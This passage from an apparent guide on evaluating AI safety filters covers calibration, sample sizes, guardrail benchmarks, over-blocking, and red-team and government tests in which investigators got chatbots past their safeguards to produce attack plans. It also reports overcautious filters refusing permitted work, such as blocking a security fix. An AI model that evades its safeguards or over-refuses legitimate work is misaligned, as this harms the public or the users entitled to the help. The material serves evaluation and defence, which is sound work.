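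The comparison leaves out the option of having no filter. At a base rate of 1%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.102 per item for OLMo-2-7B and 0.010 for letting everything through. Even when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, having no filter gives the lower loss, at 0.100 against 0.151. A false alarm rate of 10% is too high for a service where harmful content is rare, unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The imaginary service's filter, with its much lower false alarm rate, is better than no filter once a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm (4,995 / 900).

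### What a score of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the content is unsafe only if the filter is well calibrated. To check, the team counts how many of the test items that scored around 0.8 are actually unsafe. Expected calibration error summarises such checks. To calculate it, the team sorts items into bands by the filter's confidence, measures the gap in each band between that confidence and the actual results, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of items.

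Hu found that general-purpose models are badly overconfident when they act as filters. On average, the six main models were 94% confident in their decisions and right 74% of the time. A simple correction called temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. It converts the model's confidence into odds, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back into a confidence. The team fits the temperature on labelled items. With a temperature of 5, a confidence of 99% becomes 71%. The best temperatures in the study ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

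Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the items or any decision, so it can't reduce misses or false alarms. Before correction, OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest calibration error of the six models, but it missed the most harmful content.

The ranking of a filter's decisions by confidence matters if people review the lowest-confidence ones. To simulate this review, Hu removed the least confident half of each model's decisions, and the average error rate fell from 26% overall to 15% on the rest. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, but OLMo-2-7B still got a quarter of its remaining decisions wrong.

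Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of unsafe and acceptable items. Among items that score 0.8, four are unsafe for every acceptable one. The odds in the test started at 1 to 1, so a score of 0.8 multiplies them by 4. At the imaginary service, the odds start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 999, or a chance of about 0.4%. This calculation assumes that unsafe and acceptable requests in traffic score like those in the test. If they don't, the team has to recalibrate the filter on labelled traffic.

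### How many test items are enough

A filter that catches 90 of 100 violating items has an estimated recall of 90%, but a different 100 items might have given 86% or 93%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of violating items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a guardrail catches 90 of 100 violating items, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and it narrows to about 88% to 92% if the guardrail catches 900 of 1,000.

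A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. A filter that misses 1% of violating items would still catch all 300 in a test about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). So a filter that catches all 300 could still have a miss rate of about 1%, or 10 misses a day at the imaginary service. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of violating items tested. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 violating items with no misses.

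Measuring a false alarm rate takes a larger sample than many teams expect. With 5 false alarms in 1,000 acceptable items, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. At the imaginary service, that means about 2,100 to 11,600 false alarms a day, and precision could be as high as 30% or as low as 7%. With 500 false alarms in 100,000 acceptable items, the likely range for precision narrows to between 14% and 16%. Acceptable requests are plentiful, so teams have little reason to stop at 1,000.

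When two filters run on the same items, the team can compare them using only the items on which they disagree. Suppose filter A catches 90 of 100 violating items and filter B catches 86. If A caught 8 that B missed, and B caught 4 that A missed, they disagree on 12 items. Two equally good filters would split 12 disagreements at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time, so A's lead is very weak evidence that it is the better filter.

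These intervals account only for random variation in which items were selected for the test. They don't account for wrong labels or unrealistic items, which can distort the results more. Rewording 50 requests 20 times each doesn't create 1,000 independent items, because a filter that misses one version will often miss the others.

### Four recent comparisons

Four comparisons published in 2026 give an idea of what current filters can do, though all of them use far more unsafe content than a typical service would see.

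| Comparison | Test items | Share unsafe | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 prompts from three datasets | About 44%, 7% and 44% | Guardrail models, a hosted service and two general-purpose models |
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 texts | 55% | 14 guardrail models |
| *TRACE* | 1,993 prompts and 5,000 sets of reasoning and answers | 57% of prompts, 46% of reasoning, 45% of answers | 18 guardrail models |
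| Hu | About 1,400 items from seven datasets | 50% | 9 general-purpose and 4 guardrail models |

Artificial Analysis ran its comparison in June 2026 "in partnership with NVIDIA", which makes several of the guardrail models in it. The firm describes the analysis as independent but doesn't state whether NVIDIA paid for it. The headline figure is the unweighted average of each model's F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. That average is hard to interpret because the share of unsafe items differs so much between the sets. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate on all three would get an F1 of about 92% on WildGuardTest and XSTest but only 70% on ToxicChat. The firm also publishes recall and specificity, which are more useful for choosing a filter.

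Artificial Analysis also measured delay by sending each model 450 prompts one at a time and timing the full response. It ran most of the models on its own servers but had to reach OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so that service's delay isn't strictly comparable with the rest. Because the prompts were sent one at a time, the test also doesn't measure how a filter performs under heavy traffic.

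Delay is a particular problem for filters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a filter to reach a verdict without writing out the reasoning. It was 19.4 times as fast as the reasoning model it learned from when handling one request at a time, and about 11 times as fast with batches of 50. Its F1 on WildGuard's data was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the reasoning model.

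Harsh and colleagues ranked their models by recall rather than false alarm rate, but the rates in this table follow from the recall and precision they report. The last row shows the scores a filter would get by flagging every text.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | Implied false alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 69% | 46% | 76% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 77% | 75% | 31% | 76% |
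| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45% | 82% | 12% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 25% | 81% | 7% | 38% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 55% | 100% | 71% |

A filter that flagged every text would have had the highest recall and a higher F1 score than 8 of the 14 models. The false alarm rates are approximate, since the paper's chart of outcomes shows more false alarms for most models, including about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The rates are also probably much higher than the same filters would produce in ordinary traffic, because many of the "acceptable" texts were borderline. About four-fifths of them had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the cut-off.

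*TRACE*, from August 2026, tests filters on prompts, final answers and the written reasoning that many models now produce before they answer. A model can describe how to do something harmful in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, which matters if users can see the reasoning. The 18 filters averaged an F1 of 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning. WildGuard's F1 dropped from 86% on prompts to 60% on reasoning. The best filter for reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 14% of unsafe reasoning and wrongly flagged 16% of safe reasoning. Three AI models assigned most of the labels by majority vote, so the filters may have lost some points for disagreeing with those models.

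PolyGuard-8B did best on prompts, with an F1 of 91%, a miss rate of 9.6% and a false alarm rate of 9.1%. At those rates, the filter at the imaginary service would catch about 904 violating requests a day and wrongly flag about 91,000 others, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

Individual filters also rank differently across the comparisons. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard came 13th out of 14 in the study by Harsh and colleagues, but its F1 of 87% on prompts in *TRACE* was the sixth best of 18. This is probably because most of the texts in the first study are fragments of ordinary writing labelled for toxicity, while the unsafe prompts in *TRACE* ask for harmful help or content. The wording of the policy that the model receives can also change its score. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports 43.6% on an internal test of accuracy across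 several policies at once. A team that relied on only one of these results could easily choose the wrong filter for its own policy.

Hu designed the fourth comparison to show which kind of error each model makes. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini were each right on about 86% of items, but their errors differed. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% of acceptable items and missed 9% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 10% and missed 19%. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of acceptable items, including a sentence about coming out to one's parents.

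The four guardrail models in Hu's study all raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because it covers only four types of harm. Most of the models in the study are old by late 2026. Their behaviour also depended on small details of the set-up. Each model answered A to flag an item or B to let it through, and in a smaller test, swapping the letters switched the main type of error between misses and false alarms in 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

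### Over-blocking

At the imaginary service, with its false alarm rate of 0.5%, an ordinary user who sends 200 requests a month would get about one false alarm in that time. Some users would get far more. If 1% of acceptable requests concern computer security and the filter flags 40% of them, those requests account for four-fifths of all false alarms. Security engineers would find the service close to useless even though the overall rate is low. The team should therefore measure false alarms separately for the subjects and professions most likely to set off the filter.

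techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account of what this is like for the user. The author, a senior product engineer, asked Anthropic's coding assistant to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from finishing the job. An exemption would have meant waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up any special terms on data retention, with no guarantee of approval. One complaint can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a false alarm can itself reduce safety, in this case by delaying the repair of a security flaw.

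Anthropic openly accepted more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5. It wrote in its release post that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". In the most extreme case, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. Blocking one subject let it release the model for everything else. This applies the threshold argument to a case where a miss could do extreme harm, and it seems reasonable as a temporary measure. The argument is weaker for everyday work, where false alarms are far more numerous and most misses would do less harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a newer classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine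 coding and debugging.

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should be the main measure for any safety-critical use, because missing harmful content is riskier than wrongly flagging safe content. They are right that high precision can't make up for missing three-quarters of unsafe texts. But a filter that flags everything would rank first by recall, even though nobody would use it. Hu argues, by contrast, that false alarms silence users and overwhelm the people who review flags. Reviewers who have to look through 30,000 false alarms a day to find 970 real violations may well miss some of the violations.

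Artificial Analysis takes a middle position, recommending that medical tools and child safety put recall first and that social platforms, consumer chat and creative tools put specificity first. This division is too coarse for a general chatbot, where one user may want a violent short story and another may want help hurting someone. It is probably better to set a minimum recall for each severe category, choose the filter and threshold that meet it with the fewest false alarms, and weigh the harm from misses directly against the harm from false alarms in all other categories.

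techtipsy also objects that safeguards mostly stop honest people, since criminals can use models that have none. That is a good argument against blocking help that a freely available model gives just as well, because a miss then does little additional harm. It has less force against restrictions on abilities that other models lack. Anthropic makes this case for its own safeguards, describing Claude Mythos 5, the related model with fewer restrictions, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

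A service can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable Claude model may answer instead, and Anthropic says the switch is meant to be visible to the user. A weaker answer is usually better than none, so the company can set a lower threshold for flagging requests than if it refused them outright. Some requests still get no answer, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

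However, the switch makes the model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

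## Testing the whole service, including against people who try to get past it

A filter that scores well on a labelled test set may still fail to protect users, because the app they type into passes their text through several other programs, and any of those programs can skip the filter or ignore its result.

In the summer of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and, according to OpenAI, produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, and others led it to change the product's engineering or how it enforced its policy, so better classifiers alone would not have fixed every problem.

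### Faults around the filter

| Fault | What happens | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| One route has no filter | The website filters requests, but an old phone app sends them straight to the model | Send the same violating request through every route |
| The filter times out | The service passes the request on unchecked | Slow down or stop the filter in a private copy of the service |
| Text appears before the output check ends | The user reads part of a response that the service then withdraws | Record what reaches the screen from moment to moment |
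| Software shortens a long conversation | The filter reads only part of it | Use long test conversations with the violation in different places |
| Somebody changes a setting | The live threshold or category differs from the one the team tested | Compare live settings with the approved ones, then send a known request in each category |

The filter at the imaginary chatbot service catches 90% of violating requests, so it should miss 100 of the 1,000 that arrive each day. Suppose 5% of these requests come through a phone app that nobody connected to the filter. Then 50 go unchecked, the filter misses 95 of the other 950, and the service misses 145 in total. If the filter also times out on 2% of the requests that reach it and lets them through, the total rises to about 162. A new test of the filter alone would still show a 90% catch rate.

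A service can handle timeouts by blocking any request that the filter hasn't checked. If the filter timed out on 2% of all traffic, this would block 20,000 requests a day, about four times as many as the service's false alarms. Retrying the filter or keeping a smaller backup filter would avoid most of these blocks. The team has to test whichever fallback it chooses by making the filter fail on purpose, because the fallback never runs while the filter is working normally.

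For streamed text, the useful measurement is how much the user can read before the filter blocks the response. If the model writes 40 words a second and the output filter takes two seconds to react, the user sees 80 words. That may be harmless if the words are the opening of a long essay, but it is more than enough for a complete fake message from a bank.

### Known requests through the live service

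An end-to-end test sends a request as a customer would and checks the response. Each route needs violating requests from every category, plus some acceptable ones to catch a service that blocks everything.

If the input filter has stopped working but the model refuses the request on its own, the tester sees a refusal and may conclude that both layers work. The test therefore also has to check the filter's recorded decision. If the filter accepts custom blocked words, the team can add a meaningless code phrase to the list. The model has no reason to refuse the phrase, and it does no harm if it gets through. This only tests whether the filter is connected, so the team still needs real violating requests to test how well it recognizes unsafe content.

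After release, a program can keep sending known requests through the live service. One request every ten minutes on each route would find a complete outage within ten minutes. Occasional faults take longer to find. If the filter skips 1% of requests at random, a day's 144 test requests have a 76% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The requests should be ones that the filter has caught every time in repeated trials, or an ordinary miss will look like an outage. The team also has to mark the test accounts as its own so they don't inflate the abuse figures.

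Some safeguards act outside the conversation, such as alerts to parents. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which it said would notify parents about dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. If alerts worked on a quarter of such accounts, the chance of getting none from twelve accounts would be only about 3%. An outsider can't tell whether the classifier missed the messages or a later step failed to send the alerts. OpenAI could find out by tracing one test message through every step.

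The handling of user reports needs the same kind of test, because testing a filter won't show whether anyone answers complaints. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, describes what happened when the group reported harmful ChatGPT content to the company.

### Rerunning the full set after every change

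A team should rerun its whole test set whenever it changes the model, the policy or a filter, a practice software engineers call regression testing. A new model can change the results even if the filters stay the same, because the output filter receives different responses. A new policy can change which outcomes are correct, so the team has to relabel the affected items before rerunning them. Hosted filters can change without notice, which is a reason to run the set on a schedule as well.

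An update can raise the overall score and still introduce a serious problem. Suppose the old version of a service blocked 900 of 1,000 violating requests and the new one blocks 905. The new version may block 45 requests that the old one missed but miss 40 that the old one blocked. If most of those 40 concern fraud, the update has made the service worse for a bank. The team should therefore list every request whose result changed and read the new misses before release.

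A language model's answers to the same request usually vary, so one attempt per item isn't enough to test the model's own refusals. If a model answers a prohibited request one time in ten, a single attempt will miss this 90% of the time. Ten attempts have a 65% chance of exposing it.

Tests need to be rerun even after a change meant to improve safety. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT's teen mode. Some of the advertised protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some got worse in the new mode.

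### When two layers miss the same requests

Suppose the imaginary service adds an output filter that misses 20% of harmful responses, and that the model answers every request it receives. The input filter misses 10% of violating requests. If the two filters' errors were independent, both would miss 10% × 20% = 2% of violating requests, or 20 a day.

The filters' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are harder for any filter to recognise. In this invented example, users state their purpose openly in 800 of the day's violating requests and disguise it in the other 200.

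| | Open | Disguised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Input filter misses | 20 | 80 | 100 (10%) |
| Output filter would miss | 80 | 120 | 200 (20%) |
| Both miss | 2 | 48 | 50 (5%) |

Each filter has the same overall miss rate as before, and the two filters' errors are independent within each column. But 50 harmful exchanges get through each day instead of 20, because both filters are weak on the disguised requests. With the same two miss rates, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and at 100 the second filter would catch nothing that the first one missed.

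The correct formula is

share missed by both = input filter's miss rate × output filter's miss rate on what the input filter missed

In the table, the last term is 50%, far above the output filter's overall 20%. The team can measure it by running the output filter on the items that got past the input filter. The effect was milder in OpenAI's image checks, where 27 violating images got past both filters instead of the 20 or so expected from multiplying. Two filters with the same training data or base model will probably share more errors than two with different origins.

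The filters' average performance over all traffic doesn't describe the risk from someone who is trying to get past them. Most users who get a refusal give up or ask something else, but a determined user rewrites the request based on the result and tries again. After enough attempts, most of that person's requests are of the kind the filters handle badly.

### Red teaming measures effort

A fixed test uses the same items whatever the service does, so the percentage blocked has a clear meaning. A red team instead bases each new attempt on the result of the last. If the service blocks 98 of the team's first 100 attempts, the testers study the 2 that worked and write more like them. Their success rate may then rise quickly, so the final percentage blocked depends largely on when they stop.

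The more useful result is how much effort the testers needed to make the safeguards fail. That figure means little unless you know the testers' skill, their access, the reward they were offered and what counted as a failure. Getting one forbidden answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every forbidden question. If several teams take part, the fastest time matters as much as the average, because one team's method may soon be available to everybody.

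How much access testers have can make a large difference to their results. CyberScoop reports that for the 2025 tests, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic also gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers. An ordinary attacker has none of this, so these testers probably need less time to get past the safeguards than an outsider would. The time they take is therefore a cautious estimate of the service's strength. They can also tell the company which part failed.

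### The bounties for Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known results of this kind concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, input and output filters meant mainly to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trains them on examples that AI models generate from a "constitution", a written list of what the filters should allow and forbid. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions. In the first round, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found none.

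That prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic rebuilt it and ran a fixed test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. In February 2025, the company opened a public demonstration with eight levels to get through. In about a week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and four of them got through all eight levels. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used what Anthropic called a borderline universal jailbreak.

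*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor. It runs a low-compute check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute and reads the response together with the conversation that led to it.

| | Prototype | Public demonstration, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated testing time | Over 3,000 hours | 3,700 hours | 1,700 hours |
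| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline | None |
| Harmless requests refused | Too many for practical use | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | Too high for practical use | 23.7% | About 1% |

The successor costs much less and raises far fewer false alarms. At the imaginary service, it would wrongly refuse about 500 extra requests a day, compared with about 3,800 for the filters in the middle column. However, the 0.38 figure behind the 3,800 estimate came from only 5,000 conversations and could be due to chance.

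It is much less certain that the successor is harder to break. At a rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, testers would find nothing in 1,700 further hours about 63% of the time, or about 40% of the time if the borderline case counts as a second jailbreak. So the successor could be no stronger than the 2025 version and still have produced this result. The calculation assumes that every hour of testing is equally skilled, which is surely wrong, but the participants' skills would have to differ a lot to change the conclusion. In the successor's tests, Anthropic counted one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. That rate is hard to interpret because testers can make any number of feeble attempts.

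### What "none found" shows

When a red team finds no failure, testers with a particular level of skill, access and reward didn't succeed in the time allowed under the test's rules. This is some evidence of the system's strength, since a weak system would probably have failed. The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty shows that the prototype was at least hard to defeat across all ten questions at once.

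The rule of thumb for a perfect score on a fixed test gives a rough upper limit here too. With no failures in 3,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as about one per 1,000 hours. If each of the 1,500 abusive accounts at the imaginary service spent an hour a month trying, the service could expect up to about 1.5 universal jailbreaks a month. Each one could spread to other users, who would need no skill or time to use it.

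A bounty can also miss weaknesses. A real attacker may need the answer to only one question and may accept a vaguer answer than the rules require. A bounty on weapons questions doesn't test how the service handles fraud or self-harm. Some people who could break the system may also prefer to keep their method to themselves rather than sell it for $15,000.

### From test results to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps for turning such evidence into a judgement about a whole service.

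1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". The developer also names the kinds of attacker it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
2. **Plan the safeguards.** The plan covers safeguards that stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, those that keep dangerous people from getting access, and the maintenance that keeps both effective.
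3. **Gather evidence.** Fixed tests, red teaming and automated attacks all count, on single components or on everything together. Outsiders should either produce some of the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New attack methods can make a safeguard inadequate after release.
5. **Decide whether this is enough.** The developer writes down why the evidence and the plan justify its confidence, shows the argument to outside reviewers and ideally publishes a version without the sensitive details.

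The institute's example requirement in the first step is absolute, and testing cannot confirm that safeguards will always prevent something. A team needs a measurable requirement, such as a minimum number of hours that a skilled outsider must spend to get one kind of help that the safeguards are meant to block.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows where such a number could come from. It summarises an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, an imaginary developer has a red team estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to evade the safeguards. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so the developer may test the components separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", along with results from tests of what the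 AI model could help people do and an analysis of who might try. The uplift model calculates how far the extra effort would discourage real misuse. If the estimated risk is below a limit set in advance, the developer can release the system.

A much simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Analysts think that 200 people a year would seek one kind of dangerous help from the system. The red team needed 40 hours to get that help, and the analysts guess that 5% of those people, or 10, would keep trying that long. Capability tests suggest that one in ten of them could then do serious harm that they couldn't have done without it, which gives one extra case a year. The developer's limit is two, so it releases the system. A few months later, someone earns a bounty by finding a method that takes only four hours. If 40% of those people would keep trying that long, the estimate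 rises to eight cases a year, and the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the service.

The institute's example requires this kind of updating during deployment, using repeated evaluations or a permanent bounty. Much depends on guesses. If 15% of people, rather than 5%, would persist for 40 hours, the first estimate would have been three cases, and the system should never have been released. Red teaming can measure the hours, but not how patient real criminals are. Still, if a developer writes its guess down, other people can dispute it, which they can't do with a general assurance that the safeguards are strong.

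### The GAO's covert tests

Companies set the rules of their own bounties, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and other matters for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling the companies. It chose these four because they were the most used platforms, and randomly assigned each a scenario involving either mass casualties or economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, identifies the platforms only by letter in its results.

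Safeguards on all four platforms reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators overcame them in every case with common techniques. Each platform produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, according to the summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, but the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

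A test that counted only whether safeguards reacted would have given all four platforms a perfect score. A team's own tests should also record whether the testers ended up with the harmful material, because that was the result that mattered in the investigation.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the test only once on each platform. One success proves that the safeguards can fail, but it can't show which platform is safest or how often an attacker would succeed. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

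Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but said it couldn't verify the results. Google replied that the investigators had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

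Google's point is fair, since a test from the spring is weak evidence about a model released in the autumn. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The GAO could find out by giving investigators the same goals and the same 12 hours with the current models. Repeating only the old prompts would be too easy a test, because the companies may have blocked those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

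### Tests with simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios about planning violence. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website on children's safety online, reports that the accounts were in the United States and Ireland. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help.

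ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, with Perplexity at 100% and Meta AI at 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. The wide range shows that the failures were avoidable.

The GAO's investigators nevertheless got past Claude and three other platforms a few months later. The two results are compatible because the CCDH measured how often a chatbot helped in a set of scenarios, while the GAO's investigators kept trying until they succeeded. A company that relied on a test like the CCDH's could badly overestimate its protection against users who keep trying.

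In November 2026, the CCDH published a test of ChatGPT's protections for children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, and 82% when the testers used simple ways around the safeguards. ChatGPT also almost never notified parents when a child seemed to be in crisis. The article gives only the CCDH's side, with no reply from OpenAI.

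The CCDH is a campaign group, and it decided which responses were harmful, so the exact percentages depend on its definition. The gap between 41% and 82% is more informative, provided the group judged both sets by the same standard. It suggests that testing with plain requests alone would have found only half the failure rate that a slightly persistent child could reach. The finding on parental alerts is more convincing because the Youth AI Safety Institute reported much the same problem a month earlier.

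The 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT has become safer since the CCDH's 2025 test, in which 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful, according to Education Week (2025). The drop is too large to be explained by chance if the responses were independent, but many of the 2025 responses shared a prompt because the test used only 20 predetermined prompts for each invented teenager. The products and the promises under test had also changed by 2026. To find out whether ChatGPT had become safer, the CCDH would have to send the 2025 prompts to the current version and judge the answers by the 2025 standard.

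## What a request-response log has to record

A team reads its request-response log to work out why the service blocked or allowed something, often weeks afterwards. By then the team may have changed the model, the policy or the threshold, so each record has to include everything that affected the decision.

### One complete record

Suppose a user complains that the imaginary chatbot refused to help with a training exercise. The service now has an output filter as well as its input filter, and it logged the refusal as follows.

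| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | What else was happening then? |
| Account identifier | a7f3-91c2 | Has this user done the same before? |
| Conversation identifier | c-5521, fourth message | What came earlier? |
| Request | "Now write the text message for the staff test." | What did the user ask for? |
| System instructions | Version 12, which allows help with workplace training | What had the deployer told the model to do? |
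| Input filter | Version 8, fraud score 0.31, threshold 0.5, passed | Did the filter run, and how close was the decision? |
| Model version | chat-2026-10 | Which model wrote the response? |
| Tool calls | Web search for "bank card alert text", two results | What outside material did the model use? |
| Response before filtering | "Your card is locked. Reply with your PIN to unlock it." | What did the model write? |
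| Output filter | Version 5, fraud score 0.83, threshold 0.6, flagged | Did the second filter agree with the first? |
| Policy version | Fraud rule 3, which forbids any message a fraudster could send as it stands | Which rule applied? |
| Action taken | Replaced the response | What did the service do about the flag? |
| Response after filtering | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | What did the user see? |

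The input filter checked only the latest message, which mentions neither a bank nor money. That message scored below the threshold, so the request went to the model. The system instructions allowed help with workplace training, so the model looked up how banks word their alerts and wrote a convincing fake alert. The output filter scored the alert 0.83, and the service replaced it with a prewritten message.

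The block was correct under fraud rule 3, but the user was probably honest, and the system instructions had told the model to give the help that the service refused. The instructions conflict with the policy, and adjusting either filter wouldn't fix that.

The team also has to keep the full text of every old policy and set of instructions, or the version numbers will be useless.

### Removing one field at a time

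The log has to record the response both before and after filtering. The team needs the original text, not just the prewritten refusal, to judge whether the output filter was right to flag it. They also need the response after filtering to confirm that the block worked, since the user might have read half the message before the service withdrew it.

If the log omitted the request, reviewers would see a fake bank message without knowing that the user wanted it for a staff test. Without the conversation identifier, they couldn't find the three earlier messages in which the user described the exercise. OpenAI has a similar difficulty when it monitors its models for misaligned behaviour. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the deployer's requests use certain features that preserve context between calls. For other requests to the same interface, it can send an alert instead.

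Without the input filter's score, the team couldn't tell that a threshold of 0.3 would have caught the request. The record also needs the filter's decision, because a blank score could mean either that the filter timed out or that the logging failed. It needs the threshold in force at the time, too. If the team lowers the threshold to 0.3 in December, someone who later reads the score of 0.31 might conclude that the filter had malfunctioned.

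A log has to record the policy version that applied to each request. If a later policy allows fake messages for training, a reviewer who applied it to an earlier blocked request would wrongly count the block as a false alarm. The log also needs the model version, so the team can tell whether an update made the model more willing to write such messages. Without the system instructions, the team might blame the model for doing what the deployer told it to do. The team also needs the tool calls to check whether the model took the wording from a web page.

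The log has to record the action taken, because a flag alone doesn't prove that the service blocked anything. The team also needs the account identifier to distinguish an honest trainer from a fraudster on a fiftieth attempt, and the timestamp to put the records in order and match them to an outage.

### Allowed requests

A team has to log the requests that the input filter lets through as well as those it blocks. A log of only blocked requests would be much smaller, and the team could use it to find false alarms but not misses. At the imaginary service, all 100 of a day's misses are among the 994,105 requests that the filter lets through.

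The team might not notice if the filter got much worse. If a faulty update cut the number of violating requests caught from 900 to 450, misses would rise from 100 to 550, but the log would shrink by only 8%, from 5,895 records a day to 5,445. The team could easily mistake that drop for a day with less traffic.

The log also has to record what happens after a block. Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* describes a 2024 experiment at the software company Elastic in which a conversation moved gradually towards forbidden help. The content filter caught the first clear abuse, but the conversation then changed direction and continued unblocked. A log of only the blocks would have missed the rest of the conversation.

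### How teams make the logs

A team can log requests and responses from inside the app or through a proxy, a program that passes them between the app and the model. Ayenson built a simple prototype proxy that forwarded each request, ran extra checks and stored the results with the text. It saved only the latest message from each request and had no field for the individual user. Ayenson suggests adding that field so that a team can count attempts per person.

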